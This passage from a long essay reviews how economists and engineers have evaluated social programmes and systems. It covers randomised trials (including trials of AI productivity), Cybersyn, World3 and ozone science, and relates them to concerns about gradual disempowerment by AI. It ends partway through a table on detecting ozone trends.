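Cain and Wissoker (1987), in *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages?*, considered the reported rise in breakups both odd and overstated. The least generous plans guaranteed $3,800 to a couple with two children and $3,200 to the mother if she left, about what ordinary welfare already paid her. These plans gave couples a financial reason to stay together, but breakups seemed to rise under them. The original researchers suggested that the experimental payments were less shameful than welfare and easier to get. Cain and Wissoker answered that easier access might lead a woman to leave sooner but would rarely determine whether she left at all, so a count from the first two years would exaggerate the effect. Using every year of data and separating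 the effect of the payments from that of the training, they estimated that the payments increased breakups by about 14%, which was not statistically significant. After they corrected for other biases, the estimate fell below 5%.

Riddell and Riddell traced the finding on divorce to Seattle alone. Neither Denver nor Manitoba showed any effect. In Seattle, the groups assigned by lottery differed before the experiment began, by more than chance should produce. If Riddell and Riddell are right, a faulty lottery in one city helped to defeat a national reform, and researchers took nearly fifty years to establish this.

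### LaLonde's test of the alternatives

Most programmes did not choose participants by lottery, so economists usually compared participants with similar people in national surveys and adjusted for differences between the two groups. LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986) tested whether these adjustments worked. It used the National Supported Work programme of the mid-1970s, which offered jobs for 9 to 18 months to women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and school dropouts. Administrators had chosen participants at random, so LaLonde knew roughly what effect the adjusted comparisons should have found.

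In 1978, after the programme, 297 male participants earned $5,976 on average and 425 men in the control group earned $5,090, so the estimated effect was $886. The two averages had standard errors of $402 and $227, which combine as

standard error of the difference = √(402² + 227²) ≈ $462.

LaLonde's own figure was slightly larger, at $476, so the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a loss of about $50 to a gain of about $1,800.

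He then set aside the control group and replaced it with men from two large surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics and a sample from the Current Population Survey. The table gives some of the effects he estimated for men, in 1982 dollars:

| Method | Randomised controls | Panel Study men | Population Survey men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in 1978 earnings | 886 | −15,578 | −8,870 |
| Same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | 798 | −8,067 | −4,416 |
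| Difference in earnings growth, 1975–78 | 847 | 425 | 1,714 |
| Adjusted for all recorded characteristics | 662 | −1,228 | −805 |

The choice of method hardly mattered with the randomised controls, but with the survey men an economist could have reported that the programme reduced participants' earnings by thousands of dollars a year or that it raised them by nearly twice the true amount. Without random assignment, nobody could have known which figure to believe. The Panel Study men had earned $19,056 on average in 1975, against $3,066 for the participants, and no adjustment reliably made up for that difference. The $425 estimate is fairly close to the benchmark, but it fell to −$749 when LaLonde adjusted for the participants' being younger.

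Later economists discarded survey members who were nothing like the participants. Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba did this in 1999 by estimating each man's chance of being in the programme from his characteristics, and they came close to the experimental result. Imbens and Xu re-examined the data with newer methods, which gave largely similar estimates once the groups were comparable. But the same methods also estimated that the programme had caused large losses in 1975 earnings, before it had begun, so the survey men evidently still differed from the participants in ways that nobody had recorded. Imbens and Xu conclude that non-experimental methods can sometimes recover the right answer, and that such checks help economists judge when they do.

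In the 1990s, development economists began using randomised trials on a large scale. Mexico used one to evaluate Progresa, which paid poor mothers to keep their children in school and take them to clinics, and Michael Kremer and his colleagues ran trials in Kenyan schools. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan founded a centre for such work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2003, and Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer won the Nobel prize in economics in 2019. By then the field met most of the five tests well. A trial directly measures the effect of an intervention, and governments and donors regularly commissioned trials. Researchers needed little causal theory to run them, which helped the method spread but made the results hard to explain.

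### Corruption, null effects and transport

Campbell, who had criticised the Head Start study, argued in a 1976 paper on planned social change that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the activity it measures. This is known as Campbell's law, and it resembles Goodhart's law with more emphasis on cheating. When Nixon promised to reduce crime, some police departments downgraded offences to less serious categories. In Texarkana, where the school system paid contractors according to pupils' test scores, the contractors taught the answers to the test. Evaluators can reduce the danger by collecting their own data, but the danger returns when an agency's budget depends on the result.

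In 1987 the sociologist Peter Rossi, who had spent years evaluating social programmes, proposed a gloomier "iron law" that the expected effect of any large social programme, properly measured, is zero. He added that better evaluations are more likely to find no effect. Rossi was partly joking, and the income experiments are an exception, since paying people clearly changed how much they worked. A null result may also mean only that a trial was too small to detect an effect. The $886 gain in LaLonde's benchmark was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it was also compatible with a gain twice as large. Still, many programmes that looked successful in weaker studies failed in randomised ones, and before the trials their supporters had no reliable way of knowing whether they worked.

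The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright object that people expect too much of trials that do find an effect. In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), they point out that randomisation balances the groups only on average, as the six possible lotteries above illustrate. They also argue that even a precise result does not show what would happen elsewhere, because a programme's effect depends on local conditions. Paying mothers to take their children to a clinic will not improve the children's health if the clinic has no staff. Experimenters reply that they can repeat a trial in different places. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues tested a package of livestock, training and support for very poor families in six countries and found lasting gains in most of them. Honduras was the main exception, partly because disease killed many of the chickens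 that families had received. These results support both sides, since the package worked in most of the countries but the researchers needed local knowledge to explain the exception.

### When effects spread to other people

The notation *Y<sub>i</sub>*(1) and *Y<sub>i</sub>*(0) assumes that a person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. When people compete for the same jobs, this is false. Consider a town with 100 job seekers and 40 vacancies, where coaching helps people to do better in interviews but creates no new jobs:

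| Share coached | Coached people hired | Uncoached people hired | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 of 100 | 40 |
| Half | 25 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 40 |
| All | 40 of 100 | – | 40 |

In a hypothetical trial that coaches half of a town, coached people have a 50% chance of getting a job, compared with 30% for everyone else. The comparison is fair, and coaching gives each person a real advantage. But if the government then coaches everyone, nobody gains, because the coached people in the trial took their extra jobs from their neighbours. An ordinary trial compares treated and untreated people while a fixed share of the others are treated, whereas a government wants to compare a society in which everyone is treated with one in which nobody is.

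Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues designed a French trial, published in 2013, to separate these effects. In each of 235 local labour markets, they drew lots to decide whether 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of eligible young graduates without work would be offered help finding a job. They then drew lots within each area to decide who would get the offer. They could measure the harm to graduates who missed out by comparing them with graduates in areas that had no programme. After eight months, graduates who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job, but partly at the expense of those who had not, especially where jobs were scarce. The gains also faded, and the programme seemed to have very little net benefit.

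Spillovers can also be beneficial. Dennis Egger and colleagues, working with the charity GiveDirectly, gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. They randomised which villages received the money and varied the share of villages treated in each wider area. The money amounted to more than 15% of the local economy's annual output. Recipients spent it in local shops, so households and businesses that received nothing also benefited, and prices hardly rose. In their 2022 paper, they estimate that each dollar raised local income by about $2.50, which happens to match the multiplier that Keynes drew from Kuznets's figures. A trial that only compared neighbours within a village would have missed much of this benefit, because neighbours who received nothing were better off too.

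### Randomised trials of AI use

Economists now run similar trials on people who use AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI usually raises productivity on particular tasks by 20–60% in controlled studies and by 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces.

Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, randomly gave some of 1,174 adults an AI assistant for a business problem, then set everyone further work without it. The assistant improved performance overall and helped less educated people much more. Heavy users did well on the assisted task even if they made little effort themselves. They did substantially better on the unassisted work only if they had also worked hard on the first task. This suggests that people who merely delegate learn little, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because participants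 chose how hard to work.

Not every trial finds gains from AI. In early 2025, the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR's later estimates could not reliably establish the current gains, according to Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

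Even where AI clearly speeds up a task, the gain may shrink before it reaches a customer. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar programmer from a year earlier. After adopting all three generations of tools, up to agents that work on their own, programmers recorded 180% more code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install. Across four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not increase.

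The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly exaggerated. As Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, since these cannot release software. Without those agents, the increase in code changes was 140%. The study was also not randomised, so LaLonde's warning applies, but Demirer and colleagues checked their results for the earliest tools against a field experiment and ran placebo tests on coding tools without AI.

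They explain the gap by human bottlenecks. People still have to review code, test it and decide what to publish, and more code does not make them faster. In their model, each stage combines the code it receives with human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If code *C* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and have equal weight, this gives

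output = (½*C*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

Doubling the code then raises output by 21%. Increasing the code by 180% raises output by 24%, and unlimited code could raise output by only 26% if human effort stays the same. This limit would disappear if AI systems also took over the reviewing and the decisions.

The bottleneck operates inside a single production process, but the effect on society also depends on factors outside that process. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that a company can turn a productivity gain into higher wages, shorter hours, more output or fewer staff. A trial inside the company might show that AI makes the people who use it more productive, but it would provide little evidence about the wages of people doing the same work elsewhere.

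This matters a great deal for gradual disempowerment, which consists mostly of such wider effects. Suppose AI weakens the bargaining power of every worker in a country, including those in a trial's control group. Wages fall equally in both groups, and the trial shows no effect. Researchers could vary AI use between towns, as Crépon and his colleagues varied job assistance, to measure the effect on local jobs and wages. That design requires most of the effects to stay within the towns. If a national government comes to depend less on its taxpayers, every town is affected at once, and researchers have no untreated society for comparison.

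## Cybernetic and system-dynamics projects of the 1970s

Some of the most direct attempts to treat a society as an engineering problem date from the early 1970s, when engineers and management scientists tried to work on whole societies without trials on smaller groups. Those in Chile and the Soviet Union planned computer networks to run the national economy, and those at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) simulated the future of the world.

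### Feedback and requisite variety

The basic idea was feedback control. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. It works regardless of what made the room cold. During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues developed a theory of feedback for aiming anti-aircraft guns. In 1948 Wiener gave the name *cybernetics* to the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

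In 1956 the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby formulated a general limit on control, the *law of requisite variety*. Under this law, a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to counter, provided that each disturbance calls for a different response. Suppose a factory could run out of coal, have a machine break down or lose workers to illness. A manager who can send for coal, a mechanic or temporary staff can deal with all three problems. Without temporary staff, the factory will lose production whenever workers fall ill, however good the manager's information is.

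If each of 100 factories can have any one of these problems or none, there are 4<sup>100</sup> possible situations, more than 10<sup>60</sup>, and no minister can prepare a response to each. But each manager faces only four situations, so a government can cope if managers handle their own problems and pass on only those they cannot solve.

### Project Cybersyn

Chile's socialist president, Salvador Allende, took office in November 1970. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over the major mining companies and 68 other firms, faster than it could find competent people to run them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at Corfo, the state development corporation, wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help. *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014) describes the system they designed, Cybersyn. Beer modelled it on the human nervous system, in which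 organs mostly regulate themselves and the brain deals with serious trouble. Allende, who had trained as a pathologist, asked for a decentralised system in which workers took part.

The first component, *Cybernet*, carried the data. The state could spare time on only one mainframe computer, so the team linked the factories to it by telex, a network of machines for sending typed messages. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* recounts that the state telecommunications company had 400 uninstalled telex machines in storage. Firms sent their figures once a day, although Beer spoke of real-time control.

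The *Cyberstride* software filtered those figures. Engineers visited each plant and chose about five indicators, such as its use of energy or raw materials. They also used absenteeism to measure "social unease", which is of doubtful validity because workers also stay at home when they are ill. The program discarded normal readings and looked for significant changes. Suppose a mill that usually makes 100 tonnes of cloth a day reports 70. This could be a single bad day, a lasting drop or the start of a decline. To judge which was more likely, the program used Bayesian statistics, which revise probabilities as evidence arrives. A reading of 99 the next day would suggest a single bad day, 71 a lasting drop and 55 a decline.

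If a reading was abnormal, the computer centre was supposed to alert only the firm's manager, who had a set time to fix the problem. If the manager failed, the alert would go to the industry's committee, then to Corfo's general management, and finally to its most senior officials. Beer called choosing these time limits "designing freedom". A very short limit would have put officials in charge of daily work, while a long one could have let a shortage spread to other factories.

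The officials would have met in the *operations room*, which had seven chairs in a circle, surrounded by screens. Its designers replaced keyboards with large buttons because they expected the users to be men who could not type. Before adopting a policy, officials would have tested it on *CHECO*, a simulator of the Chilean economy that ran on software developed by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester.

The government used only the telex network regularly. Cyberstride produced its first printout in March 1972, and by May 1973 about 27% of the nationalised firms, which together earned half of the sector's income, had joined the system to some extent. The team finished a prototype of the operations room in December 1972, but nobody used it to run the economy. CHECO remained experimental. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office processed the figures each afternoon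 and sent the results straight to Corfo without alerting the managers. In practice, the engineers had built a faster system of central reporting without the rules meant to protect the factories' independence.

### The October strike and the coup

In October 1972 an association of 40,000 truck owners went on strike, and shopkeepers and professional bodies joined them. Flores set up an emergency centre that, by Beer's estimate, handled 2,000 telex messages a day. Officials learned from these messages which roads were open and where fuel and materials were short. A Corfo official later said the network had let the government coordinate 200 trucks operated by loyalists. The government survived, and Allende made Flores minister of economics.

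Most of the evidence for the network's importance comes from people who worked on it. Workers, students and neighbourhood groups also organised their own deliveries, so nobody can say how much difference the telexes made. The strike did not test Cyberstride's statistics or the escalation rules. The telexes were useful because people could describe a blocked road or a stranded lorry in ordinary words, and others could improvise a response. In Ashby's terms, the people at each end supplied variety that five indicators per factory could not have provided.

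Flores still thought Cybersyn useful, but he concluded that it could not control inflation, restore foreign credit or stop hoarding. When truck owners struck again in August 1973, officials could still use the network to find available trucks, but they could not use it to stop opponents from attacking them.

The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. Officers tried to understand Cybersyn, failed, and dismantled the operations room. The coup left untested the central question of whether factories that kept their independence and escalated only serious problems would have produced more than factories under ordinary management. It also ended a plan to train workers to use the system. But the project had shown signs of trouble before the coup. An engineer who modelled textile factories wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met one manager who was really motivated by the central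 idea, and that people accepted the tools only to make traditional management more efficient. Medina found that engineers often ignored the workers they were supposed to consult and dealt directly with managers.

### The Soviet OGAS plan

From 1962, the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov promoted OGAS, a nationwide network that would collect and process data for managing the whole planned economy. The leadership refused the necessary funding in 1970. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) traces how Party and government agencies debated and revised such proposals during the 1960s and 1970s. MIT Press Bookstore's summary of a history by Benjamin Peters attributes the project's failure to competition among self-interested institutions and bureaucrats.

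Ministries had good reasons to object to a common network, which would have let others check their figures. A ministry that controlled its own figures could bargain for easy production targets and hide its mistakes. Individual ministries built their own computer systems instead, and these did not form a national network. Even if Glushkov's plan was technically sound, it required the most powerful organisations in the economy to give up some of their power.

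### Stocks, flows and delays

Forrester had created *system dynamics*, a method of using stocks, flows and delays to simulate how a system changes over time. A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bath, and a *flow* is the rate at which something enters or leaves it. A *delay* is the time between a change and its effect. In the world models, for example, pollution takes years to cause damage, so industry can grow past a sustainable level long before anything slows it.

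The Club of Rome, a private group concerned with global problems, commissioned a study from a team at MIT. The team built a model called World3, with five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. A simplified version of its equation for industrial capital is

capital next year = capital + *s* × output − capital / *L*,

where output = capital × (1 − *f*) / *c*.

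Here *s* is the share of output that people invest, *L* the average lifetime of machines and buildings, and *c* the capital needed for each unit of yearly output. The remaining term, *f*, is the share of capital tied up in extracting resources, which rises as the best mines and wells run out. Suppose capital is 300, *s* is 30%, *L* is 15 years and *c* is 3, so 20 units of capital wear out each year:

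| Share of capital used for extraction | Output | New investment | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 28.5 | +8.5 |
| 33.3% | 66.7 | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 60 | 18 | −2 |

Once extraction takes more than a third of the capital, the economy can no longer replace what wears out. Industry shrinks, and in World3 this also reduces investment in farming, so food runs short and deaths rise.

The team published its results for the years 1900 to 2100 in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and her colleagues. Four of its twelve scenarios have received most of the later attention:

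| Scenario | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Business as usual | Resources run down, then industry and population collapse |
| Doubled resources | Twice the initial resources, with recycling | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Much cleaner and more efficient production, higher crop yields | Population levels off, with steep declines near 2100 |
| Stabilised world | Population, industrial output and resource use level off | No collapse |

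The researchers stressed that these were not predictions. They wanted to show that growth on a finite planet tends to overshoot its limits and that removing one limit brings the next one closer.

### The critics and the modellers' replies

In 1973, the economist William Nordhaus called Forrester's earlier world model "measurement without data". He objected that Forrester had not estimated the model's relationships from evidence, and that some of them contradicted the evidence. For example, the model's population grew faster as material living standards rose, because deaths fell more than births, whereas richer countries tend to have slower population growth. Forrester and his colleagues replied that Nordhaus had compared one isolated effect with data that reflected many effects.

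A group at the University of Sussex reran the MIT models with different assumptions and reported in a 1973 book that steady technical progress in finding resources and controlling pollution could postpone collapse indefinitely. The MIT team replied that the Sussex group had assumed its conclusion, since technology takes time and money and cannot improve without limit. Simulation could not settle the dispute because each side had to choose the rate of technical progress before running the model.

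Other critics, including Vermeulen and de Jongh in 1976, found World3 very sensitive to small changes in its parameters. In the equation above, growth in capital is the difference between two large flows, so modest errors in either flow can nearly eliminate that growth. If the investment share and the lifetime are each 10% lower and the capital needed per unit of output is 10% higher, growth in the first row drops from 8.5 to about 1.1.

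Douglass Lee's 1973 article *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* criticised large models more generally. American planners had spent much of the 1960s building computer models of land use and transport in whole cities. Lee argued that these models were meant to serve too many purposes, needed enormous amounts of data, and gave results too coarse for decisions, and that their parts interacted in ways users could not follow. He advised planners to start from a particular policy problem and build the simplest model that would help with it. A government cannot work out from a broad pattern how much to change, or when, although World3's makers could answer that they were studying such patterns and had not tried to guide particular decisions.

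### Fifty years of data

In 2008 and 2012, Graham Turner compared World3's scenarios with what had happened and found that the standard run fitted best. Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) used a later version of the model and found that the doubled-resources and comprehensive-technology scenarios came closest, although the differences between scenarios were often small.

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) used a computer search to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight sets of data, mostly covering the past 50 years. Its measure of total error fell by 18%, from 0.332 for the standard run to 0.272. The recalibrated model still shows a collapse from resource depletion between 2024 and 2030.

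Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The labour force participation rate rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. The delay before pollution takes effect grew from 20 years to more than 110. The largest change raised the average lifetime of industrial capital from 2 years to 15, but 2 years is such an odd starting value for factories and machines that we learn little about the world from correcting it. The fit to data on human welfare also worsened.

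Statisticians call parameters *unidentified* when different values fit the data about equally well. The standard run and the doubled-resources run have total errors of 0.332 and 0.347, even though they collapse for different reasons. Growth looks much the same in both until a limit takes hold, so data from the growth years cannot show where the limit lies. Nebel and colleagues reply to the critics that all their test runs overshot and collapsed. But those runs shared World3's structure, and the researchers concede that its fixed relationships cannot describe a society reorganising itself during a collapse. *Understanding Global Systems Today*, which fitted the model to data from 1995 to 2012, did not assess overshoot, on the grounds that accurate data on physical limits do not exist.

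The latest comparisons have the same weakness. *A New Calculation of Global Trends* (Warm, 2026), a guest blog post published in January, compared World3 with recent data. According to *Limits to Growth Update*, Warm used motor vehicle production to represent industrial output and found signs of a slowdown that was later and more gradual than in some of the model's runs. One industry is a narrow basis for a claim about the whole world. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025) added the growth of AI data centres as a source of pollution and reported the "expected changes to dynamics". This shows that the model can be extended, but the researchers had put the link between data centres and pollution into it themselves.

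### Technical, political and accidental causes of failure

World3's main problem was technical. It needed information about limits that the world has not yet clearly reached, and faster computers have not supplied it. Serfling could estimate a normal winter from many earlier winters, but there is only one world history to learn from. World3 also lacked a client, since no authority controls world population or industrial output. Cybersyn had a client, means of intervening and daily feedback, but no working causal model of anything larger than a factory.

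OGAS faced opposition from people who would have had to supply its data, and Cybersyn's designers met milder versions of the same difficulty. Workers at one appliance factory used its production figures to argue for bonuses, and tying pay to a figure creates the pressure to distort it that Campbell's law describes. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems. He warned that officials who took his tools without the rest of the design could use them to oppress people.

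Of Cybersyn's problems, only the coup against Allende was unrelated to its engineering. The coup was not a response to any failure of Cybersyn, so the project's end is not evidence that feedback control of an economy is impossible. There is also little evidence that Cybersyn would have worked, because the novel parts of the design had barely operated.

The telex network, the one part that proved itself, is an awkward precedent for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues count strikes among the ways people keep their institutions responsive, and the network helped a government withstand one. Allende had been elected, and the strike's backers wanted to bring him down, but a dictator could have used the same network to operate with fewer willing drivers.

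## Ozone science since 1974

World3's makers warned about physical limits that nobody had measured. The chemists who began to worry about the ozone layer in 1974 also had only one planet to study, but they could measure the rates of the important reactions in a laboratory, and they had about half a century of ozone measurements. Governments responded with the Montreal Protocol of 1987. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), they have since phased out nearly 99% of the substances the protocol bans.

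### Dobson units and the first stations

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 30 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In the 1920s the Oxford physicist Gordon Dobson built an instrument that compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly. Haze dims both about equally, so their ratio depends mainly on how much ozone is overhead.

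Scientists express the result in Dobson units. A reading of 100 units means that all the ozone above the station would form a layer 1 millimetre thick if it were brought down to ground level at standard temperature and pressure (NOAA, 2026). The world average is about 300 units, or 3 millimetres.

The longest ozone record comes from Arosa and Davos in Switzerland, where measurements reached their hundredth year in 2026, according to *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando* (2026). Many more stations opened for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research campaign, and British observers began regular measurements at Halley Bay on the Antarctic coast around then. They wanted to understand the atmosphere and were not looking for industrial damage, but their records gave later scientists a baseline from before the damage. Kulveit and colleagues say society-level alignment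 lacks such a baseline.

### Molina and Rowland's hypothesis

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They hardly react with anything, which made them safe to use indoors but meant that nothing near the ground removed them from the air. Measurements by the British scientist James Lovelock in the early 1970s suggested that nearly all the CFC-11 ever released was still in the air.

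Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would eventually happen to it. In a 1974 paper in *Nature*, they argued that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then goes through two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom destroys ozone through two reactions. In the first, it reacts with an ozone molecule to form ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, a free oxygen atom reacts with the chlorine monoxide, forming ordinary oxygen and releasing the chlorine atom to start again. A single chlorine atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, which is why a gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air could matter.

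Chemists could measure the speed of each reaction separately, which economists cannot do with the parts of Keynes's multiplier. Even so, their forecasts of ozone loss changed a great deal as they found new reactions and remeasured old ones. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979 and 2–4% in 1984. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, while the estimates were still changing.

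### Halley Bay and the satellite data

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Halley Bay had been dropping every southern spring. The October average had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. The observers had switched to a different instrument in 1982, and the low readings had continued. No model had predicted this. Chemists had expected a slow loss of a few per cent, mostly around 40 km up, but a third of the ozone had gone, most of it from much lower down. Scientists now define the ozone hole as the area with less than 220 Dobson units (Kovac 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*).

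A NASA satellite recorded the hole, and its software marked readings below 180 units as suspect but kept them, contrary to a popular story that it threw them away. In 1984 NASA researchers noticed a cluster of suspect readings over Antarctica from October 1983. They compared these with reports from the American station at the South Pole, which gave about 300 units. The discrepancy gave them reason to doubt the satellite, but the station's figures were wrong. The researchers still submitted a summary of their findings to a conference in December 1984, five months before the British paper appeared. Their data then showed that the low ozone covered an area the size of the continent, which a single station could not have established.

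### The 1987 flights

Scientists had three main explanations for the hole. Winds might be lifting ozone-poor air from below, nitrogen compounds from a recent peak in solar activity might be destroying the ozone, or chlorine from CFCs might be responsible. The chlorine explanation needed new chemistry, because free oxygen atoms are scarce in the lower polar stratosphere and Molina and Rowland's second reaction would be too slow. Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed in 1986 that stable chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of icy clouds during the polar winter and release chlorine in a form that the spring sunlight splits. Luisa and Mario Molina then found a cycle that needs no free oxygen:

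ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

The first reaction requires two ClO molecules to meet, so doubling their number makes it four times as fast. This helps explain why ozone loss became so large within a few years even though CFC levels were rising at a steady rate.

In August and September 1987 NASA flew a converted spy plane from southern Chile into the polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the cold Antarctic air. On 16 September its instruments recorded chlorine monoxide rising to about one part per billion, at least a hundred times the usual level at that height, while ozone dropped by more than half. Even small changes in one gas coincided with opposite changes in the other.

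Air inside the vortex differs from the air outside in many ways, so this match alone could have misled the scientists, much as comparisons with men drawn from surveys misled economists about job training. But on a flight on 23 August, chlorine monoxide was already high inside the vortex while ozone was still close to normal, so the rise in chlorine monoxide came before the ozone loss. Using the measured chlorine and reaction rates from the laboratory, the scientists could also account for most of the rate of ozone loss.

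Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the same day as the September flight. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the ozone hole out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it. The delegates relied instead on models in which continued growth in CFC use would cause serious ozone losses worldwide. An international panel did not conclude until 1988 that CFCs were the main cause of the hole. But the hole had alarmed the public, and governments might have taken much longer to agree without it.

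### Ozone depletion potential

The negotiators needed a way to add up gases that do different amounts of damage. Donald Wuebbles, an American atmospheric scientist, had proposed one in the early 1980s, the *ozone depletion potential* (ODP):

ODP of a gas = ozone destroyed by a tonne of the gas / ozone destroyed by a tonne of CFC-11.

For a gas whose only ozone-destroying element is chlorine, a good approximation is

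ODP ≈ (*n*/3) × (137/*M*) × (*τ*/52) × *r*.

Here *n* is the number of chlorine atoms in a molecule (CFC-11 has three), *M* is the molecular weight (137 for CFC-11) and *τ* is the average time in years that the gas survives in the air (about 52 for CFC-11). The last term, *r*, is how readily the gas releases its chlorine in the stratosphere compared with CFC-11. HCFC-22, which many manufacturers adopted for air conditioners, has one chlorine atom, a molecular weight of 86.5, a lifetime of about 12 years and an *r* of about 0.28. Its ODP is therefore

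(1/3) × (137/86.5) × (12/52) × 0.28 ≈ 0.034.

A tonne of HCFC-22 does about 3% as much damage to the ozone layer as a tonne of CFC-11, partly because reactions in the lower atmosphere destroy most of it before it gets there. The Montreal Protocol still uses an older value of 5.5%. Governments need a fixed number to write into law, even if chemists later improve on it.

Under the original agreement, industrial countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. They calculated the total by multiplying the tonnage of each gas by its ozone depletion potential (ODP) and adding the results. CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, had an ODP of 0.8 relative to CFC-11, so cutting 1,250 tonnes of CFC-113 counted the same as cutting 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11. Each government could start with whichever gas was easiest to replace.

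The unit was usable years before the science settled because it is a ratio of the damage from two gases. If a model exaggerates the effect of chlorine on ozone, it exaggerates the damage from both, and much of the error cancels. Scientists could therefore compare the gases fairly well while forecasts of the total loss still varied by a factor of four or more.

### Substitutes and producers

The treaty was also easier to carry out than its global scope suggests. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. In 1986 DuPont said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988, days after the international panel released its findings, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Large producers had some reason to welcome a worldwide rule, since they were well placed to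 sell the substitutes and their competitors had to follow the rule too.

Halving CFC use would not have stopped chlorine from building up. The treaty required experts to reassess its controls at least every four years, and governments tightened them repeatedly. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought the date forward to 1996. The first substitutes, HCFCs, still damage ozone a little. The hydrofluorocarbons that followed barely affect it but are strong greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

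The comparison with AI is probably weakest on ease of substitution. Putting chlorine in the stratosphere was a side effect of refrigeration, and a different gas could keep food just as cold. In gradual disempowerment, the harm comes from replacing people, which is what a company pays for when it buys AI to save on wages. If a substitute left people in their jobs, the company would have no reason to buy it.

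### How long a trend takes to detect

After the cuts, scientists had to find out whether ozone was recovering. This is difficult because the amount over any one place varies from month to month. Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues (2026) write in *Stratospheric Ozone* that most of the variation within a year comes from winds moving ozone around the lower stratosphere.

Elizabeth Weatherhead and colleagues (1998), in *Factors Affecting the Detection of Trends*, calculated how many years of monthly data are necessary:

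*n* = [(3.3*σ*/|*ω*|) × √((1 + *φ*)/(1 − *φ*))]<sup>2/3</sup>

Here *n* is the number of years, *ω* is the trend per year, *σ* is the standard deviation of the monthly values with the seasonal cycle and trend removed, and *φ* is the correlation between one month's deviation and the next. If *φ* is high, months of low ozone tend to follow one another, so each new reading adds less information.

The formula follows from the standard error of a trend, which is roughly *σ*√((1 + *φ*)/(1 − *φ*)) / *n*<sup>3/2</sup>. A trend counts as real at the usual 95% level if the estimate is at least about two standard errors from zero. If the true trend were exactly two standard errors, half the estimates would fall short, so Weatherhead and her colleagues added another 1.3 standard errors, which gives a 90% chance of detecting the trend. Setting *ω* equal to 3.3 standard errors and solving for *n* gives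 the formula.

Suppose that *σ* is 3% of the average amount of ozone. The table compares a decline of 4% a decade, roughly what some northern regions saw in the 1980s, with a recovery a quarter as fast:

| | Trend per year | Years needed if *φ* = 0 | Years needed if *φ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | −0.4% | 8 | 12 |
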